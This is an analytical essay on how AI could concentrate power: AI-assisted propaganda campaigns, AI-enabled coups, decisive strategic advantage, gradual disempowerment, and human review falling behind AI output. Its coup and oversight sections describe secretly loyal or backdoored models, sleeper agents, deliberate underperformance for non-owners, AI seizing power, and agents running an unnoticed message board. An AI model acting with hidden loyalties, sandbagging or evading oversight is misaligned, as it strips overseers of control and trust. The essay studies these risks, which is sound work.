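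View counts can be fake. UA.News' *Researchers uncover inflated views of fakes about US Democrats* reports that Bloomberg examined 130 videos and fake newspaper pages from Matryoshka, a pro-Russian operation that targeted the 2026 US midterm elections. One video had 155,300 views but only two likes and no reposts. Views of some posts climbed to 200,000 within an hour and then stopped rising, which suggests that the views came from bots. High view counts made the operation look influential, but views from bots don't reach voters.

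OpenAI's investigations of people who misuse ChatGPT offer more detail, because the company can compare what its models wrote with what appeared online. In one Russian-linked campaign, an operator used one prompt to produce seven posts for six accounts on X. Dagens' *ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian network used to fuel covert influence campaign* reports that one post received over 150,000 views and another only 57. The account with the widest reach had more than 600,000 followers, and the smallest had 827. The same AI wrote all the posts, so the difference in views probably came mostly from who published them.

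Another Russian-linked group used ChatGPT to promote a fake think tank. OpenAI sampled 36 articles that the think tank's website attributed to experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere. *OpenAI shuts down Russia-linked ChatGPT accounts over ‘covert influence campaign’* (Avcıoğlu, 2026) reports that most of the group's posts received few views, although some associated Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 subscribers.

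The influence operation that OpenAI has rated most serious so far made little use of AI's ability to write in volume. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that Russian operatives claimed to have posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet reported that one of these events took place. After a Polish report about it, a far-right member of the European Parliament proposed banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country. The operatives used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and in some of those reports they took credit for events they hadn't caused.

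An Iranian operation in the same investigation relied more on AI for its content. It invented seven journalists and offered articles under their names to small publications. According to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*, OpenAI found almost 100 of these articles in roughly a dozen outlets. The operators also generated batches of political comments, which attracted little engagement. OpenAI concluded that, across these campaigns, false stories in established media reached more people than networks of fake accounts.

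These operations were all caught, and careful operators may be harder to find. OpenAI can see what people do with ChatGPT, but no company can watch or switch off an open model running on someone else's computers. Still, the available cases suggest that AI has reduced the cost of producing propaganda more than it has increased the attention people give it.

### Scarce attention and rival persuaders

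Some political scientists expect this pattern to continue. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues argue in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) that most people will keep consuming relatively little political news and that large, lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve. They expect AI to help most with producing material and monitoring people, especially for groups that previously lacked the resources.

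Tappin, a co-author of Hackenburg's studies, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that a widely seen post may reach a hundred times as many people as a typical one, but the best-written message is rarely a hundred times as persuasive. In the experiments above, AI had less than twice the effect of debaters. An influencer with ten times the audience could have more total influence without using AI, and one who also used AI would have even more.

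Knowing that a message comes from AI doesn't seem to protect people much. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues reached this conclusion in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). Chen and colleagues also found that their chatbot was about equally persuasive whether it called itself a human or an AI.

People's limited attention can also make them more vulnerable. Schroeder and colleagues describe swarms that send a journalist or politician thousands of abusive messages, each apparently from a different person. Such an attack succeeds if it drives the target out of public life, even if it persuades no one.

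Another method needs almost no human readers. Schroeder and colleagues report that a pro-Russian network called Pravda has copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI companies will collect them as training data. If this works, chatbots could repeat the claims to users who would never have read the original sites. The existence of these websites doesn't show how much they have changed any model's answers.

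Competition may also limit persuasion. If two rival parties each used 10,000 copies as described above, each might gain 455 supporters, and their efforts would roughly cancel out. But if one party could reach five times as many people as the other, it would still gain 364 more supporters than its rival. Rivals' efforts therefore cancel out only if they have similar access to both AI and audiences.

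Schroeder and colleagues doubt that honest swarms could balance dishonest ones. Posts that provoke anger and fear often spread further than careful ones, and honest campaigners won't impersonate people or exploit their emotions. This is a reasonable concern about social media, but the experiments with conversations are slightly more encouraging. In those experiments, plain facts worked better than most other strategies, and honest campaigners can use facts too. Small charities and activist groups could also afford advocacy as good as what only wealthy organisations could buy before.

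Even if every campaign had the same AI, its supplier could have an advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the models could influence the outcome by deciding which positions the models will argue for. If a model argued slightly less well against a particular tax, every copy would have the same bias in every conversation about it, without needing to communicate with the others.

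## AI-enabled coups and the replacement of people whose cooperation rulers need

A company that decides which positions its models will argue for can influence people, but those people remain free to disagree. If AI systems also did the work of soldiers and officials, whoever decided which orders the systems obeyed would have a more direct kind of power and could use the systems' speed and numbers.

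Today, a president who orders an illegal arrest needs police officers to make it, a clerk to record it and a guard to lock the cell, and any of them can refuse, stall or call a journalist. This check often fails, since dictators have found many willing helpers. But dictators still have to keep many supporters content, and writers on power concentration worry that a fast, obedient and numerous AI workforce would end that need.

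### How officials and workers stopped a coup in 1920

Early on 13 March 1920, about 5,000 soldiers marched into Berlin to overthrow Germany's elected government. Their leaders were General Walther von Lüttwitz and Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist civil servant. The defence minister wanted the army to resist, but most of the generals he consulted refused to let soldiers fire on other soldiers. The government fled, and Kapp declared himself chancellor.

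Kapp then found that he couldn't govern, and he gave up after four days. The Social Democrats and the trade unions called a general strike, which stopped the trains and cut off gas, water and electricity in the capital. Many senior civil servants ignored his orders, and the central bank refused to pay out money on his signature.

If AI systems had been doing all these jobs, the strike would have had little effect, because automated trains and power stations keep running when workers stay at home. Kapp wouldn't have needed the systems to be loyal to him, as long as they carried on with their normal work. Owners and engineers could still have switched them off, but he could have threatened a few hundred engineers much more easily than millions of strikers.

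Replacing the civil servants with AI would have helped Kapp only if the new systems recognized his authority as chancellor. The bank would have been a harder obstacle because he had no authority to withdraw money. An automated bank controlled by the same directors would have blocked the withdrawals, just as the directors did.

Replacing the soldiers with obedient AI might have saved the government. Kapp got into Berlin because generals refused to fight him, and drones that obeyed the defence minister could have stopped his men outside the city. But if the drones had obeyed Lüttwitz, who had commanded the region's troops until that week, the plotters would have had a force that never deserted. The outcome would have depended on whom the machines obeyed as well as how many people they had replaced.

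### Three ways for a few people to gain control

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe three conditions that would make it easier for a few people, or even one, to seize a state. The AI they have in mind would surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and could control robots good enough to replace soldiers. They think a company could run millions or billions of copies of it by 2030, if each copy needed no more computing power than a human brain.

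One condition that could enable a coup is an AI workforce openly loyal to the head of an institution. In one example, an army facing a dangerous rival hurriedly buys robots that must obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which takes priority when the two conflict. The head of state often formally commands the army, so requiring the robots to obey that person would seem legitimate. Officers may also be reluctant to let a weapon judge which orders are lawful. Today's military AI systems just follow instructions, and their human operators are responsible for staying within the law.

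The number of AI systems matters more than their speed here, because a leader can do without a workforce only after replacing most of it. A robot guarding a gate gains little from thinking 100 times faster than a person. But a leader may not need to replace the whole army, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

AI could also have a hidden loyalty. The head of an AI company might order the AI systems that do its research to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, which an army might eventually buy. A company could derive an entire workforce from one compromised model, whereas a spy agency has to recruit each human spy separately. The AI systems doing the research would also write code faster than people can read it, which would help to conceal the change.

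Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they have a chance to act on it. These demonstrations don't show whether a hidden loyalty would survive several generations of training and testing by outsiders. Copying also creates a weakness for the plotter, because an auditor who finds the loyalty in one copy has found it in all of them.

The remaining condition is exclusive access to the most capable systems, where speed and the number of copies both matter a great deal. A system that thinks ten times as fast as a person and never stops does 30 working days of thinking in one day. Davidson and colleagues estimate that one project could control the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion human workers, compared with about 20 million people working in research and development worldwide. They say this could exceed the world's present effort on military research,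 hacking and strategy by orders of magnitude. The top of their range would, but the bottom equals only a quarter of the world's research workforce, and millions of copies on one project would duplicate some work.

Companies already keep their best models to themselves for a while. OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024 and still hadn't released it four months later, and the model it used for the Navier–Stokes problem was not available to customers. Some employees also have access to versions that don't refuse harmful requests. As models become more dangerous, companies will probably restrict access further, perhaps leaving only a few executives or officials with full use of them.

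These conditions can reinforce one another. A secretly loyal model could do excellent work for its master and deliberately mediocre work for everyone else, giving him exclusive access to its full abilities. After a coup, he could also replace the people who had helped him.

But he would then depend on the AI. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems with goals of their own might help with a coup and later take power for themselves. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post about their work, thinks a coup would make such a takeover much easier, because the plotter would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use people to control it. This might make a well-informed plotter hesitate, though people have attempted coups with very unreliable allies.

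### Training AI to refuse

Davidson and colleagues propose replacing the human check with several new ones. Developers would train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. Armies would buy AI from several independent companies, divide control of it among many officers and keep an off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. More tentatively, they suggest a rule that autonomous weapons must never fire on a country's own citizens.

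Independent auditors would search models and their training data for hidden loyalties. Developers would keep a digital fingerprint of each model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. The security rules would have to apply to senior executives, because they are most able to demand an exception.

Training could make AI systems refuse to join a coup more reliably than people ever have. A plotter who needs 1,000 soldiers can find them in an army of 100,000 even if 99% refuse, but would find none among 100,000 copies of an AI that always refused. However, an argument that persuades one copy may well persuade the rest. Human soldiers differ from one another, so it is hard to win them all over and hard to be sure that none will join.

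An AI that obeys the law must also decide what the law is, and coup leaders usually claim the law is on their side. Davidson and colleagues consider having AI systems follow a court or committee in unclear cases, but point out that a committee that every AI obeyed could stage a coup itself. If each model judged for itself, one might accept a clever loophole. They recommend an extremely large effort to find and test difficult cases before anyone relies on these systems.

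Some of the safeguards would slow the systems down. Requiring several officers to approve an order puts people back into the process, and a government in an arms race would be tempted to remove them. Sharing powerful systems more widely makes exclusive access less likely but gives more people a chance to misuse them. Davidson and colleagues would share hacking tools first with the people who protect important computers, and would share strategic advice much more widely, including with opposition parties.

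### Whether a short lead can become dominance

A coup leader has to overcome only one state. Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources big enough for complete domination of the world. As Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) summarises his argument, leading technology projects have typically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If progress became fast enough, a project that started only slightly later could still be far inferior when the leader reached superintelligence.

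Suppose two developers work at today's pace and one is three months ahead. The leader automates its research and speeds up tenfold. Its rival reaches the same point three months later. Meanwhile the leader has made

3 months × 10 = 30 months

of progress at today's pace. Davidson's own estimate is similar. He sees a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as three recent years. That is nine times the recent pace, and Davidson and colleagues compare the resulting gap to the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Whether adding agents would accelerate research this much is disputed.

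Once the rival has automated its own research, it will need only three months to reach the leader's current level. The leader's advantage is therefore large but brief, and several things could reduce it.

| Situation | Leader's advantage, in months of progress at today's pace |
|---|---|
| The example above | 30 |
| A fifth of research can't be accelerated | 11 |
| The rival already works at three times today's pace | 10 |
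| The leader's methods leak after one month | 10 |
| They leak after one month, and a fifth of research can't be accelerated | 4 |

The second row uses the formula for serial bottlenecks, which reduces a tenfold speed-up to about 3.6-fold. In the third row, the rival finishes its remaining three months of work in one month. A leak helps a rival only if it has enough chips to use what it learns, so a leader could protect its advantage by buying up chips. The leader might also lobby for restrictions on competitors or sabotage their training runs.

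Even without any of this, a small lead becomes proportionally larger if growth keeps accelerating and all developers follow the same path, as MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. If capability doubles every 12 months, a developer three months ahead stays about 1.2 times as capable as its rival. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, a developer with the same three-month lead is 1.25 times as capable as its rival after one doubling, twice as capable after three and five times as capable after five.

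Growth like that can't continue, since all further doublings would have to fit into the next three weeks. The leader will hit a limit, and the rival will hit the same one three months later. The lead becomes dominance only if the leader uses it to gain something the rival can't take back before the rival catches up.

Replacing people with robots quickly is difficult because factories take time to expand production. If robot output doubles every year, it rises only 19% in three months. If it doubles every month, it grows eightfold in the same period. MacAskill and Moorhouse think doubling times could eventually fall to months, or even to weeks or days, but they expect growth to start more gradually because people will have to help build the first advanced robots.

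They also calculate that an insect-sized armed drone for every person on Earth would fit in one large aircraft hangar. But making eight billion drones in three months would require about 90 million a day, over 25 times the world's daily output of smartphones. A leader who wanted to act quickly would do better to hack robots that an army already owns, particularly if many of them run the same software. This is possible only where armies have deployed such robots widely.

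### Nuclear weapons as a test case and a deterrent

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it didn't take over the world. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 7*, the commenter JoshuaFox suggested that it could have done so by attacking Soviet cities while it built more bombs. Another commenter, Lumifer, replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Grace found JoshuaFox's view plausible, but added that a small group inside the United States would have found it hard to dominate the world that way.

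A state that led in AI today would face several countries with nuclear weapons. Amodei isn't confident that these weapons would deter a state with far better AI. He suggests that AI might locate nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or attack the satellites that detect launches. The state might also use AI surveillance and propaganda to take control of a country without ever creating an obvious moment for a nuclear response.

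These are possibilities, and an attacker would need them to work almost perfectly. If a country has ten submarines at sea and an AI has a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, it has only about a 60% chance of finding all ten. Few governments would accept a 40% chance that at least one survives to retaliate. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a group of people to use a decisive advantage, partly because people are averse to such risks. The risk of retaliation may therefore deter human rulers more than it would deter an AI acting on its own.

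### How far apart developers are

The known gaps between leading developers have been fairly short. When Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The lead had therefore passed among a small group of companies.

Less wealthy developers tend to follow the leaders within one or two years. The cost of building a leading model was rising 2.5-fold a year, while the compute needed to reach any given level of performance was falling threefold a year, so a follower could match a two-year-old leading model with about a ninth of the compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek had recently come close to the best models with relatively little compute. Over 20 groups had trained models at near-record cost since 2020, up from four in the previous two decades.

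More recently, in mathematics, a researcher at Anthropic and a university colleague claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes problem about 11 weeks after OpenAI's agents finished theirs. The two results address different versions of the problem, and we don't know how much each owed to the people involved. But the timing fits a gap of months between the companies better than a gap of years.

The gap between countries may be wider in hardware than in software. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that China was second only to the United States in AI capabilities but several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity.

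A three-month lead is a reasonable assumption for companies in the same country. But the gap that matters for a coup is between the best system a company has in private and the best that anyone else can use. Public tests can't measure that gap, and a delay of a few months before release would widen it much more if research were ten times as fast.

### Who might seize power

MacAskill and Moorhouse use "human takeover" for the danger that whoever controls superintelligent AI will use it to take power. They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, while courts, parliaments and voters speed up much less. They calculate that at ten times the pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum. Likewise, if a court took six weeks to hear a case against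 the leader in our example, the leader would make as much progress before the ruling as now takes over a year.

They also describe ways to turn a temporary lead into lasting power without an army. A company could buy land and rare minerals before others understood their value, file huge numbers of patents, or influence the rules for its industry. These methods depend on others still respecting the company's contracts and patents, and a government can change that. A company with enough money and political influence might prevent such a change, but would still need officials to cooperate.

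A regime that took power this way could also last longer than past dictatorships. Human supporters change their minds, and successors may want different things. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a regime could store its values in AI systems and copy them unchanged, as religions have preserved their scriptures. But exact copies might not keep the interpretation of those values fixed, since religious groups that share a scripture have disagreed for centuries about what it means.

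Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, because China combines advanced AI, an autocratic government and extensive surveillance. His next concern is democracies with advanced AI, followed by undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and then AI companies. Companies have the models, the chips and daily contact with millions of users, but they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. Much of what they would need to build to take over would be illegal or at least very suspicious.

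He thinks human reluctance currently limits repression, and that AI could remove this limit. The number of people a state can employ also limits repression. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees in 1989, or one for every 180 citizens. Karnofsky's population of AI copies would have been enough for about 19 per citizen. Amodei fears that AI could read a whole country's communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, even people who have never said so openly.

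Competition between states wouldn't protect people from their own rulers. Amodei believes only comparably powerful AI could defend a country against another's drones and hackers. But even if several states were too strong to conquer one another, each could still repress its own people, who would have no such AI to defend themselves.

His proposals include refusing to sell chips to China, supplying AI to democratic governments for defence, and banning its use for mass surveillance and propaganda at home. He also wants more people to share control of autonomous weapons, so that a handful of people can't run a drone army alone. He acknowledges that it's awkward for him, as the head of an AI company, to discuss the danger from such companies. He also has a commercial interest in restrictions on Chinese competitors and in sales to governments, though that doesn't make his arguments wrong.

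These proposals would make the leading country safer from a rival country by keeping the rival behind, but they would also raise the stakes of a coup in the leading country. Davidson and colleagues warn that whoever seized power there might go on to dominate the rest of the world.

### Why the rest of the world might win

Paul Christiano gave the best sceptical reply to Bostrom in *Superintelligence 7*, years before he himself warned about AI takeover. He argued that new technologies usually spread because inventors gain more by selling them than by keeping them to themselves. He added that a small group with better technology would still do research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless its technology was good enough to make up for its size. He estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else.

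That increase would make the team's output equivalent to $10 trillion, only about an eighth of the world economy at the time. The commenter diegocaleiro objected that a project wouldn't need to outproduce the world if it could steal from it or take control of its armies. Christiano answered that other people were much more likely to seize a rich company's assets by force than to let the company take theirs.

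AI projects have since grown much larger. In January 2025, the Stargate project announced plans to build $500 billion worth of data centres. A project spending $100 billion a year would need to become only 100 times as productive to reach Christiano's $10 trillion. He had also made an exception for rapid, unexpected jumps in capability, which he then thought unlikely. He now considers sustained acceleration more likely than not. This weakens his old argument, although it would still apply if the whole industry accelerated together.

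Grace adds that companies normally sell their technology, and copies that work for many customers give nobody a strategic advantage. Her point is weaker for models that a company keeps for its own use.

If a government confiscated an ambitious company's AI, it would protect the world from that company, but the government would then have the best AI as well as an army and a police force. If it also merged rival projects into one, there might be no outside developer able to check the models for hidden loyalties. Christiano's argument about productivity gives little reassurance here, because a president wouldn't have to outproduce the rest of the world to end democracy at home. But the president would still need control of the systems that had replaced people, including workers like those in the banks and power stations who defeated Kapp.

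## Gradual disempowerment and the handing of decisions to faster systems

People could lose their influence even if nobody plots to take it. Companies, governments and individuals might each hand more and more jobs to AI because it is cheaper or faster, until few important decisions depend on people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen through small improvements in AI, without AI systems rebelling or even having a plan, and could become impossible to reverse.

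### Why institutions serve people

Voters can remove a government, and customers can stop buying from a company. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions also serve people because they can't run without them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them.

A government that gets most of its money by taxing wages has a financial reason to pay for schools and hospitals, because healthy, educated people earn more. If most of its money came from taxing data centres, it would gain more by building power stations. The budget could shift towards power stations even if every minister cared about people.

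People spend their wages, and that spending gives companies a reason to make food and homes. If AI does most of the work, wages shrink as a share of income, and companies sell more to one another and to the AI's owners.

Culture depends on people too. They write the songs, news and arguments, and choose which to pass on, so a belief that badly harms its followers tends to lose them. If AI systems wrote most of this material and other AI systems selected and summarised it, ideas could spread without benefiting anyone. Ideas could also change faster than people could learn which were harmful.

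When one of these institutions fails people today, they can often use another to correct it. Underpaid workers can vote for a minimum wage, and citizens whose government ignores them can strike. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI would weaken all these remedies at once. Companies that profit from AI could spend the money lobbying for laws that increase their profits, and their products could influence what people think of those laws.

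This is an argument about incentives, and nobody can test it directly yet. Countries that live on oil and gas revenue are a rough comparison, because their governments depend less on their citizens' work. Qatar's citizens pay no income tax and don't choose their ruler, though the state spends generously on them. Norway also earns a lot from oil, but it was a democracy before it found any and remains one. Institutions that are already strong may therefore survive a change in where the government's money comes from.

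Pensioners are a better counterexample. Most of them don't work, but politicians in many democracies treat them with great care because they vote. Votes can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs. However, pensioners live among workers whom the state does need, and most of those workers expect to draw a pension one day.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption may not hold, because mass unemployment might lead voters to restrict AI, or reduce the sales that pay for data centres. The scenarios are more plausible if people lose influence too slowly to provoke a strong reaction in any single year.

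### Why waiting for approval costs more as AI gets faster

AI's speed matters more for whether people stay in control of the work they delegate than for whether AI replaces workers, since even slow AI could replace them if it were cheap. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to be too fast for people to oversee closely, and they think a company that insisted on close oversight would be at a disadvantage.

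Two insurers might each use an AI that decides a claim in one minute. The more cautious insurer has a person spend six minutes checking each decision, so its claims take seven minutes. If a new model halves the AI's time, a claim takes 6.5 minutes at the cautious insurer and half a minute at its rival. The cautious insurer used to take 7 times as long as its rival and now takes 13 times as long, although its staff work as fast as before.

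The insurer could hire more people to handle the same number of claims, but it would have to pay them, and each customer would still wait. It could also drop the human check, or keep it and give staff 20 seconds per claim. With 20 seconds, a person would still approve every claim, but the approval would be close to a formality.

Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside made a similar argument in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). Managers who would prefer to be cautious may delegate decisions to AI anyway because they expect their rivals to. Over time, the companies that delegate most win business from the others, whatever managers prefer.

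They apply the same reasoning to armies. AI speeds up war, which makes commanders need AI even more to keep up. For example, a missile that flies at 300 metres a second and appears on a ship's radar 25 kilometres away will arrive in 83 seconds. An officer who takes 30 seconds to approve a response uses over a third of that time. At 1,500 metres a second, the missile arrives in 17 seconds, before the officer has decided.

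Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that automated forces could escalate an accident into a "flash war", much as trading programs produced the Flash Crash. Nobody has the authority to pause both armies the way an exchange could pause trading.

This pressure varies across military decisions. The ship's crew has a deadline set by physics, but a country whose nuclear submarines would survive an attack can wait until it is sure the attack is real. Its leaders would have much less reason to wait if they feared an enemy could find the submarines.

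Companies also have a reason to be careful about delegating decisions to AI. An insurer whose AI pays thousands of false claims will lose money, and may have people check claims again. Mistakes that harm someone else, or that take years to appear, discourage delegation much less.

### Reaction distance

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024) compares the problem to stopping a car. A driver travelling at 30 metres a second who needs 1.5 seconds to react covers 45 metres before touching the brakes. Perfect brakes would not shorten that distance, and doubling the car's speed doubles it.

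The argument starts from the possibility that AI will make technology and society change very rapidly. People need time to notice a problem, understand it and choose a response. If change is fast enough, people will have almost no say in what happens, and a future they don't keep choosing will probably be bad for them.

If a group of agents makes 1,000 changes an hour to a company's records and the staff take two days to notice that the changes are wrong, the agents will have made 48,000 by then. An off-switch that works instantly would prevent only later changes. In OpenAI's July incident, the company took 11 days to notice suspicious activity after the agents started their new message board.

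AI Impacts says the argument could also concern how quickly new AI systems appear, how quickly AI invents other technologies such as weapons, or how quickly society changes as a result. An off-switch doesn't help much with these changes, because they could outpace courts and parliaments.

AI Impacts lists several counterarguments, and the best is that AI should also speed up the response to danger. If a monitoring program noticed the faulty changes within a minute, the agents would have made about 17 instead of 48,000. Other counterarguments are that AI may not speed up progress much more than other technologies do, that the same worry would apply to many technologies that turned out fine, and that anyone who predicts the destruction of humanity needs very strong evidence.

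It is also unclear how much deliberate steering has contributed to civilisation's survival. But if civilisation has survived without much steering, that may be partly because its institutions needed people, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken that need.

The last step of the argument seems the weakest. An electricity grid adjusts far too quickly for people to choose each change, but it still works well for them. They decide what it is for and can change how it works. So the argument has to show that people would lose the ability to set and revise a system's goals, not only their part in its individual decisions.

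### When decisions arrive faster than people can check them

Suppose a company's agents produce 50 decisions an hour and one reviewer can check 10. Every hour, the other 40 either join a queue or go through unread. If they queue, 320 are waiting after an eight-hour day, and the reviewer would need four more days to check them. Working harder can't solve this, because the queue grows as long as decisions arrive faster than the reviewer can check them.

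The company could hire four more reviewers, or slow the agents to 10 decisions an hour and give up most of what it gained from them. It could also tell the reviewer to spend 72 seconds on each decision instead of six minutes.

Another option is to check a random fifth of the decisions and let the rest through. This works quite well against a repeated mistake. If the agents make the same error 20 times, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

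1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 99%.

But a single disastrous decision has an 80% chance of going through unread. If the agents become ten times as fast and the company still has one reviewer, the sample shrinks to 2% of decisions. The chance of seeing at least one of the 20 repeated errors falls to 33%, and the chance that the disastrous decision goes through unread rises to 98%. These figures also assume that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample.

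### A company that doubled its output

The best measurements so far come from programming, because software companies record who wrote and who reviewed each change to their code. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of using AI to double their individual output of completed changes within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 changes proposed from January 2024 to April 2026.

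By the end, the average active developer proposed 44.3 changes a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. That figure covers the 564 developers who were active for at least three months. The company attributed about 90% of the changes to AI. After allowing for everything else that changed at the company, He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI made each developer about 1.5 times as productive by this measure.

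The number of changes at the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The table's results are approximate because they combine these shares with the growth in volume.

| What happened to the change | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
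|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| All changes | 100 | 310 |

The reviewers commented on about two thirds more changes than before, but the number of changes that nobody reviewed rose ninefold because output grew much faster than the reviewers' capacity. Over the same period, the share of changes that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

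Changes that humans reviewed carefully also took longer. Before AI use took off, the slowest tenth of them needed at least 63 hours from start to finish. That minimum peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company kept up by sending fewer changes through careful review and eventually by approving some automatically.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later had to undo fell slightly. The share the company accepted fell from 91% to 85%. He and colleagues call this essentially flat, but acceptance is a weak measure of quality when the reviewers have become more lenient. The study's data also leave out outages, undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain in five years.

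One explanation is that the AI reviewers caught the serious errors. Another is that people had never caught many of them, so little was lost when they checked less. We can't tell from the study which is right. A reviewer may also read carefully and approve without commenting, although that seems less likely when such approvals have doubled for the typical reviewer.

Human review became the slow step, and a company under pressure to produce more bypassed it. The pressure came from an internal target that counted completed changes regardless of how well anyone had checked them. But this is a weak form of losing control, because the managers could bring back human review tomorrow, and nothing in the study suggests that the AI was working against them. The study also covers only one company, which gave its developers unlimited AI tools, so most others have probably changed less.

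Research on open-source software supports the same conclusion. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when a person and an AI wrote a change together, projects usually closed it without explicit review. These changes got through faster, and with less scrutiny, when the person had little responsibility for the code than when the person was a core member.

When people do review AI-written code, the review doesn't seem to go any faster. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. He et al. found no difference in the number of rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer between first human review and acceptance.

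### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this picture in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think AI will change society about as much as electricity did, and over a similar number of decades. They accept that its capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. In their view, people can decide how much power to give even a very capable system.

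"AI as Normal Technology" argues that change will be slow by separating the invention of a method from the development of products that use it and from people's adoption of those products. Factories took nearly 40 years to benefit much from electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Hospitals, courts and other places where errors are costly adopt new methods even more slowly, partly because of regulation.

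Narayanan and Kapoor also think speed rarely matters. Most work doesn't require very quick reactions or the long, fast calculations that help machines beat people at chess. When work does require speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people stay in charge of the whole.

They agree, however, that requiring a person to approve every action won't work. In most cases the person ends up approving actions without scrutiny, or the system loses to a less safe competitor. They would rather audit systems before and during use, monitor them for unusual behaviour, and limit what each can access. Automatic safeguards would stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and designers would make its actions reversible where possible. They expect this kind of control to make up a growing share of human work.

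They argue that competition doesn't always reward recklessness. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was the most careful and did best. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Where competition does reward poor safety, as it once did in steamboats and meatpacking, regulation can make companies pay for the harm they cause.

This is a strong reply to the claim that fast AI must soon run everything. Evidence from the company that He and colleagues studied supports part of this reply. Even with unlimited tools and a public target, the company took ten months to double its output, and the gain in its older code was too small to distinguish from zero. But over roughly the same period, AI went from writing a small share of the company's code changes to writing about 90% of them, a much faster shift than electrification.

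An AI system can act quickly even if an organisation was slow to adopt it. A bank may spend ten years deciding whether to let AI approve loans, and the AI may then approve each one in a second. The delay helps if the bank uses it to build good controls. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require rapid adoption, since people could lose influence gradually, over decades.

The claim that speed rarely matters also has exceptions. In the persuasion experiments, AI no longer outperformed coached debaters when researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as the debaters did. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Claude's success in raising donations counts somewhat against this, but people were giving away only part of a £1 bonus, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that such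 small sacrifices prove little.

The example of self-driving cars is reassuring only for harms like crashes, which are visible and can lead a regulator to take away the company's licence. A bank whose AI slowly becomes worse at explaining its decisions may never face consequences. The essay also leaves out military AI as a subject that needs deeper analysis, so it doesn't address the ship with 17 seconds to respond.

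*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response posted on LessWrong, objects that AI could arrive gradually and still be unlike earlier technologies. This is logically correct, because a machine that did every job would change people's position more than electricity did, even if it took 50 years to develop. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will do every job, because they expect people to move to work that AI doesn't yet do, including controlling AI.

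### AIs that check other AIs

If people are too slow to check AI, other AI systems could do it. Work would no longer queue for review, because a company that runs five times as many agents can also run five times as many checkers. Narayanan and Kapoor include AI oversight among their methods of control, and suggest having simple, reliable systems oversee more capable ones.

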